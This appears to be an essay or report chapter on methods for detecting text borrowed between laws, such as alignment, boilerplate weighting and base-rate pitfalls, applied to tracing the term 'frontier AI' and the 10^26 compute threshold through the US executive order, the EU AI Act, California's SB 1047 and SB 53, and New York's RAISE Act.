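A *language model as judge* tolerates the most rewording. The researcher gives a model two passages and asks whether one seems to derive from the other, and why. Unlike the other methods, it can take account of a changed "shall", a reordered list or an unusual exception that survived a rewrite. It is too expensive to run on every pair in a large corpus, so researchers use it after a cheaper search. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* proposes letting a model run that search itself and call ordinary text-similarity programs.

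Recent legal work has followed this pattern of searching and then judging. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), a program picked out relevant articles of the Japanese Civil Code, and a language model then decided whether they supported statements from the bar examination. The best version got 79% of 82 statements right. It used Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model far weaker than the best current ones, so its score is weak evidence of how well current models could make such judgments.

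It is harder to check whether the judge is right. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) used a language model to match legal concepts across different formal versions of the same provision. Nobody had compiled a set of correct answers, so the researchers could check only whether a model gave the same answers each time. They chose the most consistent model but acknowledged that a model can be consistently wrong. In a trace, the model may also recognise a well-known institute's text and repeat what commentators have written about its influence. Removing names and dates from the passages reduces this risk, and people should check a sample of the model's decisions, as researchers did for the labels in the US rulemaking study.

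### The Legislative Influence Detector

Most practical systems combine a fast, rough method with a slow, careful one. The Legislative Influence Detector (LID), which a Data Science for Social Good team built in 2015, is a well-documented example. It held more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation. The team estimated that aligning every pair of documents could take thousands of years. LID therefore used a search engine to pick the 100 documents most similar to the one being checked, and ran the Smith-Waterman alignment method only on those.

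*The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) found 45,405 cases of text reuse between bills and 14,137 between model legislation and bills. In one match, a Wisconsin bill banning most abortions after the 19th week of pregnancy was almost identical to a Louisiana bill from three years earlier. Many of the differences were spelling mistakes or changes such as "16" instead of "sixteen".

DSSG recommended looking mainly at matches that scored over 100, which requires at least 50 matching words at two points a word. The example clause about safety frameworks would score only 26 even if copied exactly, so LID would miss a single borrowed sentence like it at this cut-off. The cut-off was acceptable for a tool meant to find copied bills, but many of the interesting borrowings in AI law are single definitions.

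The search engine can also miss a match before alignment begins, because it ranks whole documents and one borrowed page may not put a 900-page bill among the top 100 results. DSSG says that alignment can find one page by a lobbyist in a bill of that length, which is true if the program compares the two documents. Splitting long bills into sections before the search makes a missed match less likely.

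LID couldn't match bills to model legislation that nobody had published. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (2016) describes LobbyBack, a system that tries to get around this. It finds groups of bills that share text and reconstructs the version they seem to have in common. That version may well be an unpublished model bill, but it could also be the first state's own bill, which the others copied.

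### Reducing the weight of boilerplate

Many false matches between bills come from boilerplate. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a New Jersey bill on health insurance for optometry, which opens "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly of the State". That formula alone can match ten or more words in another state's bill on any subject.

A common remedy is to give rare wording more weight. In a corpus of 1,800 bills, a phrase found in 900 might get a weight of log(1,800/900), or about 0.3. A phrase found in only three would get log(1,800/3), or about 2.8, roughly nine times as much.

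Linder and colleagues applied the same idea to whole matches. They compared the vocabulary of each match with that of 1,000 other matches chosen at random, and gave each comparison a similarity between 0 and 1. They then reduced the score accordingly:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the 1,000 other matches)

A match with a raw score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.6 keeps 40 points. A match with the same raw score but unusual vocabulary and an average similarity of 0.1 keeps 90. Discounting scores this way avoids the expense of labeling examples by hand, which Wilkerson and colleagues did to train their boilerplate filter. It also allows for wording that is partly procedural and partly about policy.

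Weighting by rarity can miss borrowed language when borrowing is widespread. If half of all AI bills copy the same definition of a frontier model, a program that calculates its weights from those bills will treat the definition as boilerplate because it is so common. Calculating the weights from bills on other subjects is safer, because ordinary legal phrases are still common there and the borrowed definition is not.

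### Where to set the cut-off

Every scoring method needs a cut-off above which a match counts. Raising it removes false matches but also loses real ones. *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* recommends a low cut-off when somebody will read every match, and a high one when the matches will go straight into statistics. A reporter looking for leads can discard 20 false matches while reading, but the same 20 would inflate a published count if nobody checked them.

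A 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, produced the best-known count of copied bills. The two newspapers compared nearly a million bills from state legislatures and Congress with more than 2,100 pieces of model legislation. They found that at least 10,000 bills introduced over about eight years were copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of those bills became law.

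The Center for Public Integrity's description of the method shows that the count was cautious. The program compared a bill with a model bill only if they shared a subject keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion". The two texts also had to share a run of at least six words, after the program had reduced words like "walked" and "walking" to their root. Each remaining pair got a score out of 100, based on the longest shared run, the number of shared runs of at least five words, and the number of shared runs of at least ten. The newspapers counted only bills that scored at least 80.

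The newspapers estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were probably copied too, though these matched less of the model bills' text. Including them would roughly double the total, so the count depends heavily on where the newspapers set the cut-off. The 10,000 bills above it are best read as a minimum for near-verbatim copying of known model bills, since the program couldn't detect bills that took an idea and reworded it. The published explanation doesn't give a measured error rate, but false matches are probably few among bills scoring 80 or more, because they share so much text with the models.

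Interviews with more than 50 sponsors provided some evidence from outside the texts. Half said they knew their bill came from a model. Another 20 said they didn't know the source or had written at least part of the bill. Five insisted that the bill was their own work, although several passages in each bill matched a model almost word for word. Sponsors' recollections are therefore useful for confirming a match but less reliable for ruling one out.

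Cut-offs from different projects are hard to compare. A score of 80 in the newspapers' system is very different from a score of 80 in LID. Some researchers use another kind of rule, such as requiring ten matching sentences between an AI bill and a model bill.

### Testing scores against known answers

Linder and colleagues ran three tests of whether high alignment scores identify bills with similar policies. They used about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. For each bill, they used a search engine to pick the 500 most similar bills, then used alignment to score about 225 million pairs. Each matching word earned three points, so the median score of 18 was equivalent to six matching words in a row. Only about 1.3 million pairs, or 0.6%, scored above 100.

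For the first test, they used lists of bills on the same policy compiled by the National Conference of State Legislatures, a non-partisan organisation that assists state lawmakers. They scored about 490,000 pairs of bills from these lists, 6% of which came from the same list. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to come from the same list, but most same-list pairs scored far lower. On a measure that combines precision and recall across all cut-offs, alignment scored 0.17, compared with 0.15 for comparing the bills' vocabulary and 0.06 for guessing. The improvement over comparing vocabulary was statistically significant but small.

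The next test used earlier research on which states tend to follow which others in adopting policies. Pairs of states that this research had linked had total alignment scores about 46% higher than other pairs, after adjusting for the years of data available. The last test compared the political views of the sponsors in nearly 90 million pairs of bills. Whether the sponsors had similar views made almost no difference to a typical pair's score, but among the highest-scoring pairs, scores were clearly higher when they did.

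Linder and colleagues conclude that text alignment has high precision and low recall. When two bills get a high score, they probably contain similar policies, but a low score doesn't show that the policies differ. The tests don't measure how often a high score is due to borrowing, because two bills can be on the same list, or have like-minded sponsors, even if neither drafter saw the other's text.

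In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) tested programs more directly, against people's judgements of 4,721 pairs of subsections from the Congress of 2009–10. Nine readers sorted the pairs into five classes: identical, almost identical, related, partially related and unrelated. Usually two people read each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The readers' agreement was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least about the partially related pairs.

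The team scored programs by their average F1 across the five classes. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Alignment scored 38 out of 100, while the two best language models, trained on the labelled pairs, scored about 77. Extra training on artificially edited subsections raised one of them to 80. That model still did much worse on partially related pairs (F1 of 52) than on unrelated ones (97).

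The team tested both methods on section pairs that Wilkerson and colleagues had labelled. The language model put 52% of the pairs in the right class, and alignment put 43%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to alignment, because the team had to use a single score to sort pairs into five classes. The two methods' scores tracked the human ratings about equally well.

Embeddings produced many false matches in the same dataset, though newer embedding models are better. Kim and colleagues selected only pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85. After they removed boilerplate, the readers still judged 2,417 of the 4,721 pairs, or 51%, to share no policy idea.

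### Why rare borrowing produces mostly false matches

Even an accurate detector can report mostly false matches if real ones are rare. If ten of 1,800 AI bills borrow from an institute's paper, a detector with 90% recall would find about nine of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also wrongly flag about 18 of the 1,790 bills that didn't borrow.

| | Bills | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly borrowed | 10 | 9 |
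| Did not borrow | 1,790 | about 18 |
| Total | 1,800 | about 27 |

The detector finds nine of the ten real cases, but it also flags about 18 others. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is therefore about 9/27, or one third.

Quoting the detector's overall accuracy would hide this. The detector is right about nearly 99% of the bills, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.4% of them. Results from a balanced test set can also mislead. If half of the bills had borrowed, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a sample in which nearly half of the pairs were related, so precision would be much higher in their sample than in a search of all bills.

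Comparing the bills with more sources makes the problem worse. If the researcher compares the 1,800 bills with 50 papers instead of one, a 1% false-positive rate across the 90,000 comparisons produces about 900 false matches. A stricter cut-off may be worth using even though it misses more real borrowings. With the original ten borrowings, a detector that finds six of them and wrongly flags only one bill in 1,000 reports about eight matches, of which six are real.

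### Checks to ask for

The false-positive rate in these calculations is invented, but a researcher can estimate the real one by running the detector on control texts. Bills on unrelated subjects would work, but technology bills that predate the institute's paper are better because they can't have borrowed from it. If the detector flags five of 1,000 such bills, the researcher should expect about nine false matches among 1,800 AI bills. Twelve matches would then be weak evidence of borrowing, and 60 would be much stronger.

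People should also check the matches by hand, without knowing which ones the researcher hopes to confirm. Ideally, two people judge each pair separately, with the reported matches mixed with control pairs and the organisations' names removed. A reader who knows that one passage comes from a famous lobby group may see copying in a phrase that would otherwise look ordinary. The sample should include some pairs from just below the cut-off, because checking only reported matches measures the detector's precision but doesn't show what it missed.

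Finally, a study should give its results at several cut-offs. Linder and colleagues did this when they compared pairs of bills by Republicans in different states with pairs by Democrats. At a cut-off of 100, 0.66% of the Republican pairs counted as similar, compared with 0.43% of the Democratic pairs. The Republican share was also higher at cut-offs of 10, 5,000 and 7,000. At 1,000, the Democratic share was slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A reader who saw only that result would have concluded that the parties didn't differ.

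## Dating the phrase "frontier AI"

Matching programs aren't much help with a phrase of only two or three words, so researchers usually trace one by looking for its earliest dated use. A single genuine earlier example disproves a claim about who coined the phrase, but the search can't prove such a claim, since an older example may exist in a source nobody has searched.

In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible innovation, complained on social media that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked him for a source. The earliest proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", though he thought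 the phrase was older. Brigitte Nerlich, who writes the blog Making Science Public, read the exchange and searched for the phrase's origin.

### Nerlich's search

Nerlich started with the Oxford English Dictionary, which had no entry for "frontier AI" but did have one for "frontier" as an adjective meaning at the cutting edge. The dictionary's first example, from 1955, is about guided missiles, and another, from 2018, lists artificial intelligence among several "frontier technologies". Anyone writing about advanced AI could therefore have come up with the phrase independently.

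She then searched Nexis, a news database, for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence". Despite the quotation marks, she got hundreds of irrelevant results, such as articles that called AI the next or final frontier. She skimmed the results from 2006 onwards, and the first real examples she found were from 2018. That March, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted researchers to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading the way on "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

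Finally, she searched Scopus, a database of academic articles, and found nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The oldest article in each set dated from 2019 and had Chinese authors. One was about medicine and the other about finance. The medical article discussed ethical problems, but "frontier" itself did not suggest danger in any of these early examples.

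If these examples count, OpenAI didn't coin the phrase. Whether they count depends on what "frontier" describes. In the minister's remark it describes the issues, not the AI. "Frontier AI research" can mean cutting-edge research on AI just as easily as research on frontier AI. The finance article's "frontier" technologies included expert systems, which were fashionable in the 1980s. Some of the examples may be translations of *qianyan*, an everyday word among Chinese officials and scientists for leading-edge work, which translators often render as "frontier". Nerlich's search shows that the two words appeared side by side by 2018, but not that anyone before 2023 used them as a name for the most capable AI models, which is what the phrase meant in the argument about the summit.

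Nerlich skipped from 2019 to 2023 and acknowledged that she was leaving out a lot. The newer meaning may well have developed in those years. News and journal databases are a poor place to look for it, because AI researchers usually post their papers online long before a journal publishes them. One such paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, refers to "frontier AI developers" and to models with dangerous capabilities. It appeared in May 2023, two months before the white paper, whose authors thank the earlier paper's lead author, Toby Shevlane, for feedback.

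A fuller search would check preprints, company blogs and archived web pages month by month from 2020. It would also have to include variants such as "frontier model" and "frontier system", each of which would return its own false matches. Economists, for instance, have used "frontier models" for decades to estimate how efficient firms are.

### From a phrase to a definition

The white paper defined the phrase in terms of dangerous capabilities and public safety. The definition in the abstract differs slightly from the one in the introduction, and four days later three people reworded it again for Anderljung and colleagues' post on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website.

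The post's wording then reached the British press. On 7 September, the day the government renamed its taskforce, the technology news site UKTN quoted the definition without attribution in *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). O'Callaghan's newspaper report used the same sentence more than two weeks later. All the versions begin with "highly capable foundation models" and mention "dangerous capabilities". The table shows the remaining words.

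| Text | Before "dangerous capabilities" | After it | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, abstract (6 July 2023) | that could possess | sufficient to pose severe risks to | public safety |
| White paper, introduction (6 July) | that could have | sufficient to pose severe risks to | public safety and global security |
| The Centre's post (10 July) | which could have | that are sufficient to severely threaten | public safety and global security |
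| UKTN (7 September) | which could have | that are sufficient to severely threaten | public safety and global security |
| O'Callaghan (25 September) | which could have | that are sufficient to severely threaten | public safety and global security |

This match is far stronger evidence of borrowing than the phrase alone, because many people could have joined "frontier" to "AI" independently. The definition is 20 words long, and a writer could have worded it differently at several points, as the white paper did. Two reporters who had never come across the Centre's sentence would be very unlikely to reproduce it exactly, including the comma before "which".

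Small differences in wording can show which version someone copied. Before the summit, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research non-profit, published recommendations that describe frontier models partly in the white paper's terms. The description uses "could possess" and "severe risks to public safety" and doesn't mention global security. This matches the abstract, so the text probably came from the paper rather than the post, either directly or through another source that quoted it.

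It is less clear whether the British government ever used the Centre's sentence, as Making Science Public believed. An article about the renaming on the news site BusinessCloud includes a 27-word sentence about the benefits and risks of frontier models that also appears word for word in the minister's statement to UK Parliament on 19 September. The sentence probably came from the government's press release in both cases. Neither text includes the Centre's definition, so the main part of the release probably didn't either.

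The definition may have been in background notes, which press officers often add at the bottom of a release. Alternatively, UKTN's reporter may have looked the term up and found the Centre's post, and O'Callaghan may have copied from UKTN. The best evidence would be the release as reporters received it, including any notes.

The government's wording is closer to the white paper than to the post. The minister's phrase, "pose significant risks to public safety and global security", shares five words with the post but eight with the white paper's introduction, which has "severe" instead of "significant". This overlap is weak evidence because the words are so common in official writing. A search of ministers' speeches from before July 2023 would show how often the government was already using them.

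### The companies' definition

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to promote the safe development of frontier models. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the members defined these models without mentioning danger, as large machine-learning models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

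In October, the UK government adopted a definition for the summit that resembles the companies' more than the institute's. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that can "perform a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed the capabilities ...". It contains both halves of the Forum's definition but in reverse order, so a text-alignment program would match only one of them. Officials said that they had built on definitions from civil society and companies, and the Forum's is a likely candidate for the corporate one.

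The added words "match or" correct a flaw in the Forum's version. Read literally, the companies' definition covered no existing model, because none can exceed the most advanced existing models. The correction is consistent with a civil servant editing the Forum's text, but someone writing a new definition could also have avoided the problem.

The UK government kept the idea of danger but moved it out of the definition of "frontier AI". In early September it had said the summit would focus on the most powerful systems and their "potentially dangerous capabilities". By October the summit covered frontier AI in general, along with narrow systems that had dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The glossary in the summit document credits Stanford University for its definition of "foundation model" but gives no source for "frontier AI".

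Anthropic's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, has the same definition as Google's because the companies published a joint text. A researcher counting documents would wrongly treat the two announcements as independent uses. The Frontier Model Forum has since revised its definition and now describes frontier AI as the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art at a given time.

### Institutes, companies and government

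The definition with the danger clause came partly from industry too. Four of the white paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's "a few", but the paper's notes single out three people for significant contributions that included writing, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The company also published the paper on its website. OpenAI staff therefore helped write the definition that turned the phrase into a regulatory term, though Stilgoe was probably wrong that the company coined it.

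Some of the definition's words may also have had an earlier corporate use. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a policy expert who pointed out that Microsoft had used "highly capable foundation model" in a policy paper in May 2023. The white paper's definition begins with the same words. A first-use search should therefore cover the distinctive parts of a definition as well as the term it defines.

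The same organisations also discussed definitions elsewhere. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes workshops that CSET held in summer 2023 with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Participants considered how regulation should define "frontier AI", and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors. Anderljung and Tim Fist, two of the white paper's authors, were affiliated with CNAS.

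Some people had ties to both the developers and the government. Paul Christiano, who joined the taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, had previously run a team at OpenAI, according to Computer Weekly. Sara Hooker, one of the white paper's authors, commented on the government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. The discussion paper still uses the government's definition, which has no danger clause, so a personal connection didn't guarantee that the wording would carry over. With so many possible routes, it is also hard to establish which one a particular phrase took.

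### Choosing a term for its audience

Policy advocates were openly discussing how "frontier" would sound to officials. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* was meant to help people choose an accurate term that wouldn't put off their audience. It compared six options, including "superintelligence", which sounded like science fiction to many people, and "advanced AI", which was plain but vague.

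"Frontier" seemed to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. The post cites John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a proposed science law called the Endless Frontier Act. However, one person associated the word with American expansion and colonialism. Anyone who used it might also seem sympathetic to industry, which had already adopted it.

The post is good evidence that some advocates chose their words for effect, but it doesn't show that they persuaded anyone in government to adopt this phrase. It does suggest one way wording can spread without groups copying each other's papers. If several groups follow the same advice about terminology, their submissions will use the same terms, and a researcher may mistake this for agreement among independent sources.

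The post also points out that if "frontier" means the most advanced current models, a model leaves the category when better ones overtake it, whereas under the white paper's definition, a model that could be dangerous stays in it however old it is.

### Arguments about the term

Stilgoe also thought that the risks on the summit's agenda were "mostly imaginary" and that the government should have asked about people's actual hopes and fears. Gina Helfrich argues in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that the term "frontier AI" feeds hype, draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, and carries colonial associations. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues ask who controls the agenda for "frontier AI" and who stands to benefit from it. They think these questions matter more than testing models before release, which took up much of the discussion at the summit.

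Jernite (2026), in *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, objects that the term implies a single frontier, on which bigger models are better and a few large companies are ahead. Developers could also compete on cheap training, transparency, speed or small size. Jernite works for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company has an interest in drawing attention to smaller and more open models, but the argument that there are several frontiers doesn't depend on that interest.

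People who use the term value it mainly because it is narrow. Anderljung and colleagues expected frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop, so rules for them would affect only a few rich companies and place "few or no burdens on other developers". They wanted frontier regulation in addition to government action on the risks of existing AI. The UK government similarly argued that other international and domestic processes were better suited to dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses.

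In its first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the UK government's taskforce called for a neutral third party to develop safety tests, to avoid "AI companies marking their own homework".

Much of the disagreement is about whether harm depends mainly on what a model can do or on how people use it. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued that systems far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in new settings. That is clearly true of a biased program for screening job applicants, for example, but the model's ability matters much more when the concern is help with making a biological weapon. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about which harms deserve priority. Finding the first use of "frontier AI" can't settle that, because a term's origin, in industry or elsewhere, doesn't determine whether it is useful or misleading.

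### What lawmakers kept

Anderljung and colleagues warned that their definition wasn't precise enough for regulation. Precision matters because courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which, as LawAI notes, may differ from what experts have in mind. "Frontier" has no ordinary meaning that would tell a company whether its model is covered. The lawmakers who took up the idea changed the definition, often so that it no longer referred to danger.

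The US executive order of October 2023 dropped the word "frontier" but kept a version of the danger clause. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", whose three examples of dangerous abilities closely follow the white paper's list of four.

| White paper, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Letting a non-expert design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons | Making it easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use such weapons, or radiological or nuclear ones |
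| Producing persuasive, personalised disinformation | No equivalent |
| Unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities | Powerful offensive cyber operations |
| Evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

Apart from the missing item, the order is the same. Both texts use the unusual phrase "through means of deception", followed by "obfuscation", though other writers might well have listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The executive order also refers to "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and a footnote in the white paper mentions the "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation". These matches make borrowing very likely, either from the white paper or from a related text. One possible route is a comment that CNAS (2023) sent to the White House science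 office in July, which called for safety measures for highly capable foundation models.

The order also narrowed the definition. The white paper covers any highly capable foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities, whereas the order requires that a model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" strong performance at dangerous tasks. Until officials could write more detailed criteria, the order used a compute threshold to decide which companies had to report.

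California's legislators kept the word "frontier" but left danger out of its definition. SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, had "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models" in its title, but its final version identified the models it covered by their training compute and cost. SB 53, which became law the following year, defines "frontier model" by training compute. It defines "catastrophic risk" separately, and that definition helps determine what the largest developers must assess and disclose.

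## Following a number from law to law: the compute threshold

Drafters who borrow a rule may reword or translate the text around a number but keep the number itself, so a shared number can be good evidence of borrowing. The evidence is stronger when the second drafter could sensibly have picked many other numbers. If two towns both charge $4,137 for a permit, one probably copied the other, but if both charge $5,000, each may have picked a round number independently.

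Compute thresholds are more like the $5,000 fee. Most are whole powers of ten, and a drafter who wants to cover only the largest models has perhaps three candidates: 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations. Two drafters choosing among these at random would agree a third of the time. A shared threshold of 10^26 is therefore weak evidence of borrowing, so a researcher has to look at the details that come with it.

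### The sequence of laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) calls this the first "living example" of a compute threshold. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

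The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can change the number without a new law.

In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes a May draft that also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version instead required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later with the same 10^26 threshold but no training-cost requirement.

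New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's SB 53 was still in committee. In March 2026 New York replaced most of the act's text with text from California's law.

| Text | Threshold and unit | Money test | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | None | 10^23 for biological models |
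| EU AI Act, June 2024 | 10^25 "floating point operations" | None | Counts "cumulative" computation |
| SB 1047, final version, 2024 | 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Training cost above $100 million | 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuned versions of covered models |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" | Training cost above $100 million | $5 million for models distilled from a frontier model |
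| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the strictest duties | Counts fine-tuning and other later training |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

(Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.)

### Which details identify a source

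The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is a much better marker than 10^26. Developers train AI models mostly with floating-point arithmetic (Heim 2024, *(Training) Compute Thresholds*), and the EU's law mentions only that kind. Someone writing a California bill from scratch would have had little reason to mention integers. The order, SB 1047 and SB 53 also share the ten words before the phrase, from "trained using" to "10^26". California's drafters very likely took the wording from the order, directly or through another text.

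The tests based on training cost are evidence of a different link, between California's SB 1047 and New York's bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 1047 priced a training run at the "average market price of cloud compute" when training began, "as reasonably assessed" by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". New York's drafters added a few words but kept the cloud prices, the timing and the standard of reasonableness in the same order. They almost certainly had SB 1047 or a text derived from it.

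The figure of $100 million is weaker evidence than the formula, because it follows roughly from 10^26. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out the cost in 2024 for Nvidia's H100 chip. He assumed 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 40% efficiency and a price of $2 an hour:

Operations per chip-hour = 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18

Chip-hours needed = 10^26 / (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million

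Cost = 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

Clark then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to about $104 million. Two drafters could each have arrived at $100 million by converting 10^26 operations into dollars that year. Fewer would have chosen SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, so a later bill with that number would be worth examining closely.

The biological threshold would also be a strong marker if it reappeared, but none of the later laws in the table has it. Its absence is only weak evidence against borrowing, since drafters can drop what they don't need, and Heim thought this threshold was easy to evade by mixing in other kinds of data.

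The number 10^23 appears again in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, where it helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines, which Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reproduce in a 2026 guide to AI definitions for Aspen Digital, explain the number as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. This use of the number has nothing to do with biology, so a program that matched numbers alone would connect two rules that have no apparent relation.

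Such a program could also miss real matches. New York's official text prints the threshold as "10º26", with a raised letter o where other texts have a caret. Elsewhere the same number appears as 10²⁶, 1e26 or, when a web page loses its superscripts, 1026. A researcher should convert all of these to one form before searching.

### How the first drafters chose their numbers

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, published in July 2023, gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold regulators might set. The order's list of dangerous capabilities closely follows the paper's, so the order's drafters may well have taken the number from the paper too.

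They could also have arrived at 10^26 themselves. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado 2026) reports that no model on the market had crossed that threshold when Biden signed the order. It was the obvious round number for anyone who wanted to regulate the next generation of models and exempt existing ones.

Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, interprets both thresholds this way. He thinks a regulator picks 10^25 after deciding that models like GPT-4 and Gemini need oversight, and that the White House picked 10^26 because it didn't think any existing model was worrying enough. He had discussed thresholds with governments, so he may have been well informed, but he presents this as his own view, not the drafters' account. Maldonado sees "no strong technical basis" for any of the definitions.

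The documents don't show who chose 10^26 or 10^25, or why. Early drafts of the order or emails between White House staff might. The EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, several weeks after the order, and settled on a threshold ten times lower, so they clearly didn't just copy the American number. They may still have got the idea of a compute threshold from the order, or from the papers its drafters had read.

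Independent choice explains the later American laws less well. According to Maldonado, in February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26. If legislators in California and New York had wanted a round number just above the largest models, we would expect them to have moved up to 10^27. But 10^26 was still a natural choice if they wanted to cover the largest existing models, as the EU did. The laws' shared wording is therefore better evidence against independent choice than their timing is.

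### The likeliest family tree

All the American thresholds in the table probably derive from the order. SB 1047 used the order's wording, and the RAISE Act of 2025 took its cost formula from SB 1047.

SB 53 could have taken the threshold from either the order or SB 1047. Wiener sponsored both California bills, so his staff already had the text of SB 1047. But SB 53 and the order both have "model that was trained", where SB 1047 has "model trained", and a two-word difference isn't enough to identify the source.

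SB 53's definition also limits the law to "foundation models", which must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Miranda Bogen, who wrote the entry on SB 53 for Lenhart and colleagues, traces these requirements to the Stanford paper that coined the term, and suspects that the part about generality came from the debates over the EU's AI Act.

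The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 supports Bogen's suspicion. It defined a foundation model by the same three features in the same order, and it also used the phrases "designed for generality of output" and "distinctive tasks". Most writers would have written "distinct", as the final AI Act does. So a sentence that European negotiators discarded probably became law in California. A researcher who had collected only the final AI Act would have missed the match.

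The links between SB 53 and the first RAISE Act are harder to trace. Both require the date of a safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. American lawyers know that last phrase from the federal rules on filing a lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of a link, but the full list is more distinctive.

New York's legislature passed its bill three months before California finished SB 53, but that order doesn't show that California copied the list. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that SB 53 dates from January 2025 and that legislators amended it seven times, most recently on 5 September. The list could have entered the bill at any of these stages. It could also have come from SB 1047, which is the first place to look for a common source.

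### New York's borrowed law

How the RAISE Act came to contain California's text is much better documented. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from SB 53.

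| Provision | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as extreme harm | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
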